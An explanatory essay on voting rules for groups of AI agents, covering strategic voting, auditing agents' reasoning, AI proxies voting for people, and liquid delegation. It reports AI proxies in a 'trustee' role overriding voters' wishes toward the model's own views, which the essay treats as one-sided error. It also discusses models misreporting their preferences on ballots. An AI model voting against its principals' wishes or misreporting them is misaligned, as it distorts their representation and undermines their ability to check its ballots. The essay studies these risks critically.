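Approval voting avoids the problem if the six approve both strict drafts, which then have six approvals each to C's four. The group can break the tie however it likes. But if the six approve only their favourites, C wins again. For A to win outright, at least two of B's supporters must also approve A, giving it five approvals.

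Ranked rules do not need this cooperation. Under instant-runoff voting, A and B tie for the fewest first places. Whichever the rule eliminates, its three votes move to the other, which beats C six to four. Under ranked pairs, A beats B seven to three and C six to four, so A wins.

Borda also elects A here, with 13 points to nine for B and eight for C, but it has the opposite flaw, because a minority can win by adding a copy of its own proposal. Suppose six agents want C and four want A. With those two drafts, C wins by six to four. The four then add draft B, a copy of A that everyone ranks just below A. A now gets two points from each of its four supporters and one from each of the other six, 14 in all, while C gets 12. This resembles a Sybil attack, except that the attacker creates options instead of voters, which a language model can do in seconds.

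In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined a property called independence of clones that rules out both failures. A group of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them, as with A and B in both examples. A rule has this property if adding or removing a clone, while at least one remains, never changes whether a clone wins or, if none does, which other option wins. Plurality and Borda lack it. Instant-runoff and ranked pairs have it, apart from some complications with ties, and approval voting behaves the same way if every voter approves either all or none of the clones.

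Similar drafts are not always clones. If one department needs its money at 5:30 p.m., its agent may rank B first, C second and A last. The guarantee no longer applies, which is reasonable because the difference between A and B matters to that department. But a model that ranks options inconsistently could also place C between A and B by mistake. Shuffling the options for each agent would at least keep a group of agents from all making the same mistake because of the list's order.

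Ranked pairs has two advantages over instant-runoff voting. It always elects the option that beats every other one in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Ranking the winning option higher on some ballots also never makes it lose, which can happen under instant-runoff.

### Do models vote strategically?

An agent votes strategically if it misreports its preferences on its ballot to get a better result. Suppose the agents use plurality, ties go to C, and the tally stands at four for C, four for A and two for B. One of B's supporters can prevent C from winning by voting for A. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a ranked rule involves neither chance nor a dictator, and at least three options could each win, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem doesn't cover votes between two options, and under simple majority rule nobody in such a vote can gain by voting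 for the option they like less.

Strategic voting isn't always harmful. In the example, the vote for A gives the majority the strict limit it wants. But misreporting makes ballots an unreliable record of what agents or their principals prefer. It also favours the agents that are best at voting strategically.

There is little evidence on whether language models vote strategically. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test with 600 small elections. The model is given its own preferences, the voting rule and the four other ballots, and then votes. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether a false one would have helped, and in half of the elections one would. The researchers plan to test four kinds of instructions, including one that stresses honest voting and one that tells the model to get the best winner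 it can. They have published scores for simple baselines but not for any language model. A random ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections where that is possible, so a model would have to do better than that to show any skill. The researchers found no peer-reviewed study that measures how often models find helpful false ballots.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections. With limited information about the other ballots, Borda was relatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant-runoff was relatively hard. The high rates of self-voting in *NomicLaw* could reflect either strategic play or self-preference, because the experiment gave the agents no separate preferences that a ballot could misreport.

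An agent that can run code needs little skill to vote strategically. Five options allow only 120 rankings, so an agent that knows the other ballots can try them all. Secret ballots therefore protect against strategic voting as well as conformity. They may protect less when the voters share a base model, because an agent could estimate how the others will vote by considering what it would do in their place.

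### Checking the reasoning instead of counting the answers

Counting votes ignores the agents' reasoning, which can be a mistake when most of them are wrong in the same way. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AgentAuditor, which splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. The tree branches wherever the agents start to disagree. At each branch, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, checks the facts, logic and unstated assumptions, and chooses the better-supported side. AgentAuditor repeats this down the tree until it reaches an answer.

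The researchers replaced the final vote with AgentAuditor in four existing multi-agent systems, using small models of three to eight billion parameters. Across three sets of maths problems and MMLU, it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, majority voting always scores zero. AgentAuditor got 65% of these right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. A model that only judged the agents' answers did no better than majority voting, so the gain didn't come from adding a judge. Some of it may have come from training the auditing model on pairs of right and wrong reasoning.

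The gain was only one to two points on MMLU but three to six on most of the maths problems. Checking a calculation step by step is easier than checking whether a remembered fact is true. Kaesberg and colleagues found no benefit from a simpler check that let one agent challenge the group's final answer. Agents rejected 75% of deliberately wrong answers, but when they replaced the group's real answers on reasoning tasks, the new answers were worse in 3% of cases and did not help overall.

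An audit also gives one model the final say. When Zhao and colleagues replaced more and more of their ten agents with random voters, most voting rules held up until about four of the ten were unreliable, but the system with a single deciding agent collapsed first. A group could instead use the audit to find the step on which agents disagree, show every agent the arguments on each side without the vote count, and then vote.

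In a vote about interests, an audit can check only factual claims, such as whether a $100 limit would make the money last until 6 p.m.

### Matching the rule to the decision

When a group divides resources, simple approval voting can let a majority take everything. Suppose ten agents vote on six projects and the budget covers three. Six agents approve five of the projects, and the other four approve only the sixth. The majority's projects get six approvals each and the minority's gets four, so the minority's project is not funded. If each agent instead has ten points to divide, the four can put all 40 of theirs on their project, while the six, spreading their 60 points evenly, give each of theirs only 12. The majority could also concentrate its points, but it would then have to choose which of its projects matter most. GPT-4's votes in Zurich were most consistent with its other ballots when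 it divided points, which is some evidence that models can handle such ballots.

For a constitutional change, a group can choose among drafts with a ranked ballot and then hold a yes-or-no vote on whether the winner should replace the status quo. An agent that opposes all change could still use the ranked ballot to support a draft it expects to fail in the final vote.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Main reason |
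|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Independent secret answers, then plurality, with a check of the reasoning if agents disagree | More complex rules add little accuracy |
| Choice among drafts | Ranked pairs, with drafts unsigned and in random order | Copies of a draft neither split its support nor add to it |
| Division of resources | Equal points for each principal to divide among projects | A minority can secure what matters most to it |
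| Constitutional change | Ranked pairs to choose a draft, then a yes-or-no supermajority vote | The current rules stay unless a large share of voters prefers the new draft |

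## Can an AI agent vote faithfully for a person?

Even a good voting rule can produce bad results if the ballots don't reflect what voters want. When an agent votes for a person, its ballot should match the one that person would have cast. Some argue that it should instead match the one the person would have cast after studying the question.

### Building a proxy

Suppose Ana wants an agent to vote for her on every proposal in a large group. The easiest information for her to give it is a demographic description, such as her age, education and political orientation, but this only shows how people like her tend to vote. Her past votes, survey answers and written instructions reveal more about Ana herself. An interview can also bring out her reasons, which help when a proposal is unlike any she has voted on. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025)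 cites research in which long interviews made predictions of people's survey answers more accurate and less biased. It recommends asking people for background information and their views on specific policies, adding open-ended questions, and asking again as their views change.

The agent can use this information through prompting or fine-tuning. With prompting, everyone shares one model, and the software adds Ana's information to the model's instructions whenever it votes for her. With fine-tuning, developers train the model further on people's recorded choices. This can make it more accurate, but a model trained only on environmental proposals may be bad at predicting votes on executive pay.

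Either way, the model estimates the probability that Ana would vote yes. The agent can round this to a yes or a no, or the group can add up the probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 people a 60% chance of voting yes, rounding produces a vote of 1,000 to 0, while adding produces 600 to 400. If the probabilities are accurate, adding is closer to how the people would have voted. But Ana's vote would then be split into 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, which is hard for her to check.

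Ana also has to decide when the agent should ask her. It could ask whenever its estimate falls between 30% and 70%, or whenever a proposal would cost her more than $100. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes letting owners decide how much freedom their agents have and when to vote themselves. An agent that asks only when it is unsure won't find out when it is confident but wrong, so it should also ask about a few votes chosen at random.

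### How often do proxies get it right?

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a test that its author first published with two colleagues in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a list of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 7B 69.4% and Falcon 7B 69.3%. BERT, an older and simpler model, was right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

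The language models made better predictions than a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that was not his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule could not make a prediction.

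A harder baseline would predict the majority's choice for everyone. If 75% of people prefer clean energy to a new motorway, this rule is right 75% of the time without any knowledge of individuals. The study did not compare the models with this baseline, so an accuracy of 70% or 77% doesn't show how much they had learned about individuals. The models predicted each person's choices from only a demographic description. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was also given some of each person's own choices, its predictions matched the group's overall preferences better.

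Proxies can describe a group well even when they often get individuals wrong. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, poorly reflected which proposals the whole group liked, with an R² of about 30%, where 100% means a perfect straight-line prediction. Adding the models' predictions for more people raised R² to about 75%. But R² is unaffected by a uniform shift. If proxies understated support for every proposal by five points, R² would still be 100%, yet a proposal that 52% of people wanted would fail a majority vote.

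All six models predicted choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college-educated people than for people without a college education. Some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two options. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for such a system. Much stronger models have since replaced these six, so the scores themselves are out of date.

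He has also built proxies for political parties, using Swiss lawmakers' records from 2003 to 2023. Agents representing members of the same party discussed twelve legislative projects. Their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal viewpoints than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties.

### Judging a proxy by the group's result

A proxy could instead take part in a discussion. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2,290 people in the UK who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned models to write the criticism in a person's place, based on that person's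 opinion.

In one case, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model, with one billion parameters, only praised the draft, while the 30-billion-parameter model repeated the warning. Across the groups, replacing everyone's criticism with that of fine-tuned proxies reduced participants' estimated agreement with the final statement little or not at all. Using models without fine-tuning clearly reduced it. However, these estimates came from another model, and no participants judged the new statements.

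Jarrett and colleagues argue that a proxy represents someone well if the group's result is worth as much to the participants as it would have been with that person taking part, even if the proxy doesn't reproduce the person's words. This is a weak test of how well the proxy represents the individual, because if a proposal passes 90 to 10, a proxy that reverses its principal's vote doesn't change the result. Their formal definition takes the worst case over a range of decision procedures, which could detect such a proxy, but the experiment used only one procedure. That procedure also tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing a single person provided little evidence of how good the proxy was.

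### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose 52% of a group supports a proposal and 48% opposes it. Proxies for this group could make two kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Supporters' proxies that vote no | Opponents' proxies that vote yes | Correct ballots | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 15% | 85% | 51.4% |
| One-sided | 10% | 0% | 94.8% | 46.8% |

With random errors, 85% of supporters' proxies and 15% of opponents' proxies vote yes on average, so expected reported support is 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15, or 51.4%. The errors shrink the majority but usually don't reverse it. The chance of a reversal is about 12% with 1,000 voters and less than one in 10,000 with 10,000 voters.

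If the errors are one-sided, and proxies for 10% of supporters vote against the proposal, reported support is 0.52 × 0.9, or 46.8%, and the proposal fails. These proxies are much more accurate, and almost match the 95% in Event Horizon's argument for AI proxies. Adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. Miscasting just 4% of supporters' ballots would be enough to reverse this vote, even though the proxies would cast 98% of all ballots correctly.

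A lean in the base model could cause such errors, because every proxy running on it would tend to err in the same direction. Unequal accuracy can have the same effect. Suppose all the supporters are conservatives, all the opponents are liberals, and the proxies are right for 80% of conservatives and 95% of liberals. Reported support then falls from 52% to 44%. Gudiño-Rosero's models were less accurate for conservatives, so proxies could distort a vote in this way without any model favouring a policy directly.

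The group can look for one-sided errors by asking a random sample of principals how they would have voted and comparing the answers with their proxies' ballots. In the second case in the table, a sample of 500 people would contain about 26 supporters whose proxies voted no, and no errors in the other direction. An overall accuracy score would not show that the errors all went one way.

### Should a proxy follow wishes or interests?

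A delegate votes as the principal would, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be in the principal's interest, even if the principal would disagree. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his work.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the voter would be after a yes or a no vote, in the short and the long term. In another version, it gave scores for six successive five-year periods. The researchers then combined the scores, varying the weight given to the long term.

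The weight given to the short term can decide the vote. Suppose a model scores a yes vote at 40 for Ana in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 60 and 50. If the short term has a weight of 0.3, yes wins by 61 to 53. If it has a weight of 0.7, no wins by 57 to 49. So unless Ana sets the weight herself, someone else decides how she votes.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without describing a voter. The table shows how often the proxies' votes matched the model's own view on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, when the trustee gave heavy weight to the long term. The figures for groups of voters are averages across the models.

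| Model or group of voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees moved Republicans and people on low incomes furthest towards the model's view. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. This is the same one-sided error as in the previous example, on a much larger scale.

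The evidence for trustees comes from five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. Trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did, and for Republican voters the share of such votes rose from 68% with delegates to 87% with trustees. But every model's own view already matched the experts' on all five topics, so the experiment can't show whether trustees reasoned well about each voter's interests or simply voted for the model's own view. There was also an exception on tariffs, where GPT-4o mini's agreement with the experts fell from 64% as a delegate to 3% as a trustee.

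Because the voters were invented, the experiment can't show how accurately the delegates represented real people or whether the trustees served their interests. A safer design would have the proxy vote as a delegate and tell the principal when and why a trustee would vote differently. The principal could then change the vote.

### What people choose to tell their proxies

People may not tell their proxies everything. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) analyses a game in which two people each decide how much to tell a proxy, and telling it things takes effort. The proxy reports a position between the person's real wish and the model's prior, which is its default assumption about people in general. The more the person tells it, the closer its report is to the real wish. The group then adopts the average of the two reports.

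Suppose two departments set a spending limit in this way and the model's prior is $100. Let λ be how far a department's information moves its proxy from the prior to its real wish, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Each department wants to minimise the squared distance between the limit and its wish plus a penalty for disclosing information, which is −ln(1 − λ) in Chen and colleagues' simulations. Distances are in tens of dollars.

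If both departments want $130, each discloses more until the gain from a little more disclosure, 9(1 − λ), equals its cost, 1/(1 − λ), which happens when λ is two thirds. Both proxies then ask for $120, and the group adopts $120 although both departments want $130. Each department holds back because it benefits from what the other tells its own proxy.

If one department wants $130 and the other $70, the gain from a little more disclosure is 9, so each department raises λ to 8/9. The proxies ask for about $127 and $73. The limit is $100, the same as if the departments had voted directly. Opponents disclose more because each has to counter the other's influence.

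Chen and colleagues prove that proxies never bring the group's decision closer to its members' wishes overall than direct participation does. Proxies can still be worthwhile if voting takes a lot of effort. In both cases, proxies leave the departments better off only if voting directly is at least as bad for each department as getting a limit about $15 away from the one it wants.

People whose views are far from the model's prior must make the most effort to disclose them. Someone close to the prior can say little and may even do better than in a direct vote, because other people's proxies drift towards that person's position. A more capable model would reduce the effort needed, but as long as disclosure takes some effort, proxies will tend to favour people whose views are close to the prior.

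Chen and colleagues did not test the game on people. They find that nobody discloses everything because they assume that full disclosure carries an infinite penalty. The game also doesn't let anyone lie, but when the group adopts an average, a department that wants $130 could gain by telling its proxy that it wants $160.

### Citizens, shareholders and token holders

Lavi proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on each piece of legislation, so that a large country could have direct democracy without everyone having to read every bill. This differs from electing one AI politician to represent everyone. For example, a candidate called AI Mayor received 4,013 votes in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

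The agents would need news to form their predictions, and anyone who wanted to change the result could try to manipulate what they read. Lavi suggests letting citizens choose their agents' sources and protecting basic principles in a constitution that is harder to change than ordinary law. She says the most pressing worry is that leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it.

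She is less convincing on privacy. She argues that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and may no longer need it once power is widely distributed. But secret ballots also protect people from employers, relatives and vote buyers, and a proxy's records would show how its owner votes on everything.

Shareholder voting would be a more limited test. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Some funds now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI proxy with voting power proportional to the money invested. The proxy would explain each vote to the investor, who could correct it for future votes. The fund could cast all its votes with the majority of its investors or split them in proportion to investors'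 votes.

The proposal has not been tested with real investors. If few people will choose a ready-made policy, few may spend time teaching a proxy. The fund would then rely on agents that know little about the investors they represent, and the agents' votes would depend heavily on the base model.

Event Horizon's agents have voted as proxies in the Arbitrum DAO, under a delegation that has since expired. But the tallies mix votes that agents chose with votes that people dictated, so we can't tell from them how faithful the agents were. Another DAO could have each agent record how it expects its owner to vote before the owner gives an instruction, then compare the two. The comparison might understate the agents' accuracy, since people may be more likely to step in when they expect the agent to get a vote wrong.

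### The democratic case against proxies

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think AI proxies would take away much of what makes democracy valuable, though they concede that elected politicians often represent people badly and that proxies might eventually do better.

One objection to AI proxies is that taking part in politics is good in itself, and that people can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. But many people don't take part now, so a proxy may be voting for someone who wouldn't have voted anyway. Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could draw people into politics by explaining unexpected votes and pointing out the proposals that matter most to them. A trial could test this by recording whether people vote for themselves more or less often after they get a proxy.

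Lazar and Manuali also object that proxies treat preferences as fixed. Asking people for their views more often would partly solve this, but it wouldn't give them the chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree. A group could keep that chance by having members discuss the main principles in person and leaving only detailed votes to proxies. Fulay, Demir and colleagues similarly see proxies as a possible complement to assemblies of randomly chosen investors.

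People who lose a vote also need a reason to accept the result. A majority count is easy to understand, but the losers could reasonably doubt whether the proxies reported everyone's wishes correctly. Letting principals see and correct their ballots before the count closes would help, but only if enough of them checked them.

Finally, Lazar and Manuali doubt that proxies would preserve the variety of judgement that helps a large group make good decisions. Whether they would depends on the proxy's role. An accurate delegate preserves the variety but adds no knowledge its principal lacks. A trustee may know more, but if every trustee runs on the same model, one model's judgement replaces the separate judgements of many people.

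Lazar and Manuali note that democratic values matter much more in decisions about the power of the state than in setting rules for chatbots. Their objections also apply only weakly to agents that vote on a company's computing budget, because nobody expects departments to develop civic virtue by voting on it. The agents' votes must still be accurate, however, and checking them requires people who still have opinions of their own. If principals stop following the issues, they may accept whatever their proxies choose, and comparing the ballots with the principals' own answers would no longer reveal errors.

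## Should agents be able to pass their votes on to other agents?

A proxy votes on behalf of the principal who appointed it, but an agent can also vote on behalf of another agent. In liquid delegation, which political writers call liquid democracy, each voter either votes directly or hands its vote to another voter, who may hand it on. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes the aim as coming close to direct democracy while allowing for limits on people's time and attention. The German Pirate Party and many DAOs have used it. Agents can read every proposal with little effort, so an agent's main reason to delegate is that another agent knows more.

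### How a vote travels

Suppose the ten agents with the $1,000 budget vote on a new spending limit. Marketing's agent passes its vote to Sales, Sales passes both votes to Finance, and Design passes its vote to Research. Legal, Support, Security, Personnel and Operations cast only their own votes. In a delegation graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from each agent that delegates to the agent it chose. The arrows from Marketing lead to Sales and then to Finance, so Finance casts three votes, while Research casts two. Finance, Legal, Support and Security vote for the limit, which passes by six to four.

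An agent can recall its vote before the count closes. If Sales does so and votes no, Marketing's vote also becomes a no without any action by Marketing, because Marketing had passed its vote to Sales. Finance then has only one vote, and the limit fails by six to four.

Agents can also delegate by topic. A legal agent might pass its votes on spending to a finance agent and its votes on security to a security agent. Someone then has to decide which topic each proposal belongs to. A rule about paying for security software could go to either delegate, so whoever assigns the topics can sometimes decide the result.

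If Finance passed its vote to Marketing, the delegations would form a cycle and nobody would cast the three votes. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that LiquidFeedback, the Pirate Party's software, ignores such cycles. A program that records delegations could instead refuse any that would complete a cycle.

When a delegate goes offline, the votes it holds for other agents go uncast. If Finance misses the vote, the group loses three of its ten votes and falls short of a quorum of eight. The group could return the votes to the agents that delegated them, or let each agent name a second choice. Returning votes at the last minute is more practical for agents than for people, because agents can vote within seconds. But if the delegate abstains deliberately, its delegators may want their votes to count as abstentions too.

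### How much delegation is too much?

As the jury theorem example showed, nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 73% of the time. If all nine pass their votes to a more accurate delegate, who is right 70% of the time, the group is right only 70% of the time. Its accuracy falls because the decision now depends on one judgement instead of nine.

A little delegation can still help, for example when the better agent is one of the nine and some of the other eight pass it their votes.

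| Agents that delegate to the better agent | Votes it casts | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 71.6% |
| 4 or more | 5 or more | 70.0% |

The group does best when only one of the agents that are right 60% of the time delegates its vote to the agent that is right 70% of the time. This agrees with weighting voters by the logarithm of their odds of being right, which gives the 70% agent about twice the weight of a 60% agent. Once four agents delegate to the 70% agent, it holds a majority and the remaining ballots make no difference.

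The loss can be larger in a big group. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, describe a group in which one voter is right 80% of the time and the others, each right two thirds of the time, know only that voter. As the group grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer. If the others all delegate to the voter they know, the group is right 80% of the time, whatever its size.

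### Can delegation help without ever doing harm?

Kahng and colleagues asked whether a more careful delegation method could avoid this loss. In their model, voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and err independently. A voter may delegate only to someone it knows who is more accurate by at least a set margin. The method must be local, meaning each voter decides using only whom it knows and which of them are more accurate. The voter can't take into account how many votes those potential delegates already hold.

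The researchers set two requirements. The method must beat direct voting by at least some fixed amount in some groups of every large size. It must also do no harm, meaning that any loss compared with direct voting must shrink towards zero as groups grow. They proved that no local method meets both.

A local method can improve on direct voting only if it makes some voters delegate, for example those who know ten others and consider three of them better. One can construct a huge group in which thousands of voters are in that position and consider the same three better. The rest of the group can be such that direct voting is reliably right, but by a margin small enough for the delegated votes to overturn it. If each of the three delegates is right 70% of the time, all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, and the group is then wrong too, however large it is. Because the method is local, no voter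 can tell that thousands of others have chosen the same delegates.

A central program can avoid the problem by capping the number of votes each delegate holds. Kahng and colleagues prove that such a program meets both requirements if no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong. Their proof requires the cap to grow with the group, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. That square root grows very slowly and is still below four for a million voters. The condition doesn't set the cap for any particular group.

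Halpern and colleagues reply that the harmful groups are unrealistic. In their model, any voter can delegate to any other, and chance influences the choice. They study three patterns:

- Each voter delegates with the same probability, to a randomly chosen voter who is more accurate.
- Less accurate voters delegate more often, but choose their delegates at random.
- Each voter delegates with the same probability and tends to favour more accurate delegates.

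In all three, delegation sometimes helps and is very unlikely to do noticeable harm in a large group. It raises the average accuracy of the votes, and the largest delegate's share of them shrinks as the group grows.

The second result depends on voters choosing many different delegates, which they don't always do. A linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party received so many delegations that, as Der Spiegel reported, his "vote was like a decree". Agents might concentrate their votes more than people do. If a public register ranked agents by past accuracy and every agent that delegated chose the first on the list, that agent would hold a fixed share of the votes however large the group became. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) discusses a related result, in which accuracy falls as voters know more potential delegates because fewer of them vote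 directly.

### People delegate too much

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested delegation in a laboratory. Groups of five had one expert, and groups of 15 had three. Each expert received a hint that was right 70% of the time. The others' hints were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and each of them knew how reliable their own hint was.

In theory, delegation could help a little. In the groups of five, about one in five non-experts should delegate: those whose hints are right less than 54.3% of the time. This would raise the group's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.1%. In the groups of 15, about one in six should delegate, which would raise accuracy from 83.2% to 84.3%. In practice, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have.

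Delegation did worse than majority voting in three of four comparisons, although none of the differences was statistically significant. In 100,000 repetitions simulated by resampling the data, majority voting was right more than two thirds of the time when the two methods gave different answers. Letting people abstain worked better. People abstained about as often as they should have, and when abstention changed the result, the change was usually an improvement. An abstention increases the influence of everyone who still votes, while a delegated vote goes entirely to one expert.

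Mooers and colleagues suspected that the numbers encouraged people to delegate. Someone with a 55% hint naturally compares it with the expert's 70% and forgets that others may be delegating too. But people also delegated too much in a second experiment, where they saw no such numbers and judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. This time majority voting did best, slightly ahead of voting with abstention.

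An agent that considers only whether the delegate is more accurate than itself would make the same mistake. To calculate the right amount of delegation, as in the table above, it would need to know how accurate the other agents are and how many of them will delegate.

### Delegation among copies of one model

Language models can also delegate when answering a single question. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 12,032 exam questions 128 times. They divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight, and each group supported its most common answer. A group kept most of its vote if its answers mostly agreed, and otherwise passed most of it to groups whose written reasoning resembled its own. Those groups kept part of what they received and passed on the rest, until all the votes were assigned to answers.

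Delegation gave the right answer on 42.2% of the questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote of the 16 groups. The gain came from the 8,099 questions where fewer than 12 groups agreed on an answer. On these, delegation corrected 366 wrong majorities and overturned 185 right ones. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer and six chose the right one. The six had reasoned in similar ways, while the ten had used unrelated arguments. The ten passed much of their vote to the six, and the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

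Sakai and colleagues also derived a condition for when this happens. Suppose n groups split k to m between two answers. Let r be the ratio of the vote a group passes on to the vote it keeps, and let λ be the share of the passed-on vote that goes to the other side. If A is the majority and B the minority, delegation overturns the majority when

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

In the philosophy example, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, and the right side is 4, so the minority wins. The majority loses when its members are unsure and pass enough of their vote to the other side. A majority of 12 to 4 is safe if its members keep at least two thirds of their vote on average. The condition treats all groups on one side as identical, but it predicted the winner on 96.5% of the less one-sided questions it covered.

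The condition doesn't depend on which side is right. On one engineering question, the model was more consistent when it was wrong, so delegation favoured the wrong answer. Sakai and colleagues tested one small model on one exam. They compared delegation with majority voting and the best single group, but not with a vote that gave less weight to unsure groups, so the experiment doesn't show that passing votes on was necessary for the gain.

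A program made these delegations using a fixed rule, so the experiment also doesn't show whether agents can choose their own delegates well. Sakai and colleagues suggest measuring this as a separate ability, because an agent must know both when it is unsure and whose reasoning to trust.

### Shared errors and invisible delegates

Kahng's and Halpern's results assume that voters' errors are independent. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where information that affects many voters, such as an audit or a misleading report, becomes public after they have delegated but before the vote. It shows that choosing the delegate with the best average accuracy can then do serious harm.

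Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents are right 60% of the time on every proposal. Half of all proposals come with a misleading report. The other 100 agents are right 40% of the time on those proposals and 95% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 67.5%, so they look like good delegates. If everyone votes directly, the majority is almost always right. If the 900 spread their votes among the 100, the group gets almost every proposal with a misleading report wrong and almost all the rest right.

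Gilbert and colleagues' safest method prevents this harm by letting a voter delegate only to someone who is better in both situations, but it may allow little delegation. A second method also allows delegates who are much better in one situation and only slightly worse in the other, but it needs separate limits on how many votes delegates collect. Both methods assume that voters already know how potential delegates compare with them in each situation. Agents could try to learn this by testing one another with misleading reports.

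Agents that run on the same base model can concentrate power even if none of them delegates its vote. Suppose 100 principals each choose an agent with one vote, and 60 of the agents run on the same model. If 45 of these 60 principals give no instructions about a proposal, the model's own tendencies may decide all 45 votes. The model's developer could then change all 45 at once by updating the model, even though no principal chose the developer as a delegate. To end that influence, a principal would have to replace the agent or instruct it on every vote.

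Shared errors also change how much accuracy a group loses by delegating. The next table assumes 99 voters who are each right 60% of the time and delegates who are each right 70% of the time.

| Who casts the 99 votes | Those casting votes err independently | They always agree |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 voters | 98% | 60% |
| Nine delegates with 11 votes each | 90% | 70% |
| Three delegates with 33 votes each | 78% | 70% |
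| One delegate | 70% | 70% |

If the voters err independently, each further concentration of votes makes the group less accurate. If they are copies that always agree, they supply only one judgement between them, so delegating to a better model raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. A group should therefore measure how often its agents err together before deciding whether to allow delegation on factual questions. On questions about competing interests, delegation does not lose information in this way, but a delegate may use the votes to benefit its own department.

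### Fake accounts that collect votes

Token holders in a DAO often know little about the account they delegate to. Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar (2024), in *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains*, assume that holders who don't want to vote choose a delegate at random. They also assume that voters independently favour the better of two proposals, each voter with the same probability above one half.

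Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of picking the better proposal, and three voters hold one, two and four votes. The voter with four votes decides alone, so the better proposal wins 70% of the time. If two more agents with one vote each delegate to these voters at random, the better proposal's chance of winning rises to about 74%, because the voter with four votes often loses its majority. If the voters start with equal weights, delegation can't raise that chance and may lower it. In the worst case, an agent with more votes than everyone else combined gives them to one random voter, who then decides alone. But in a large group where voters and delegators all have equal weights, delegation makes almost no difference.

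Fake accounts make delegation much more dangerous. Splitting tokens among several accounts normally gains an owner no votes, but if holders delegate at random, each extra account is another chance to receive delegated votes. An attacker who controls 9,900 of 10,000 accounts would receive about 99% of the delegated votes. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a system that can't prevent these Sybil attacks should prohibit delegation.

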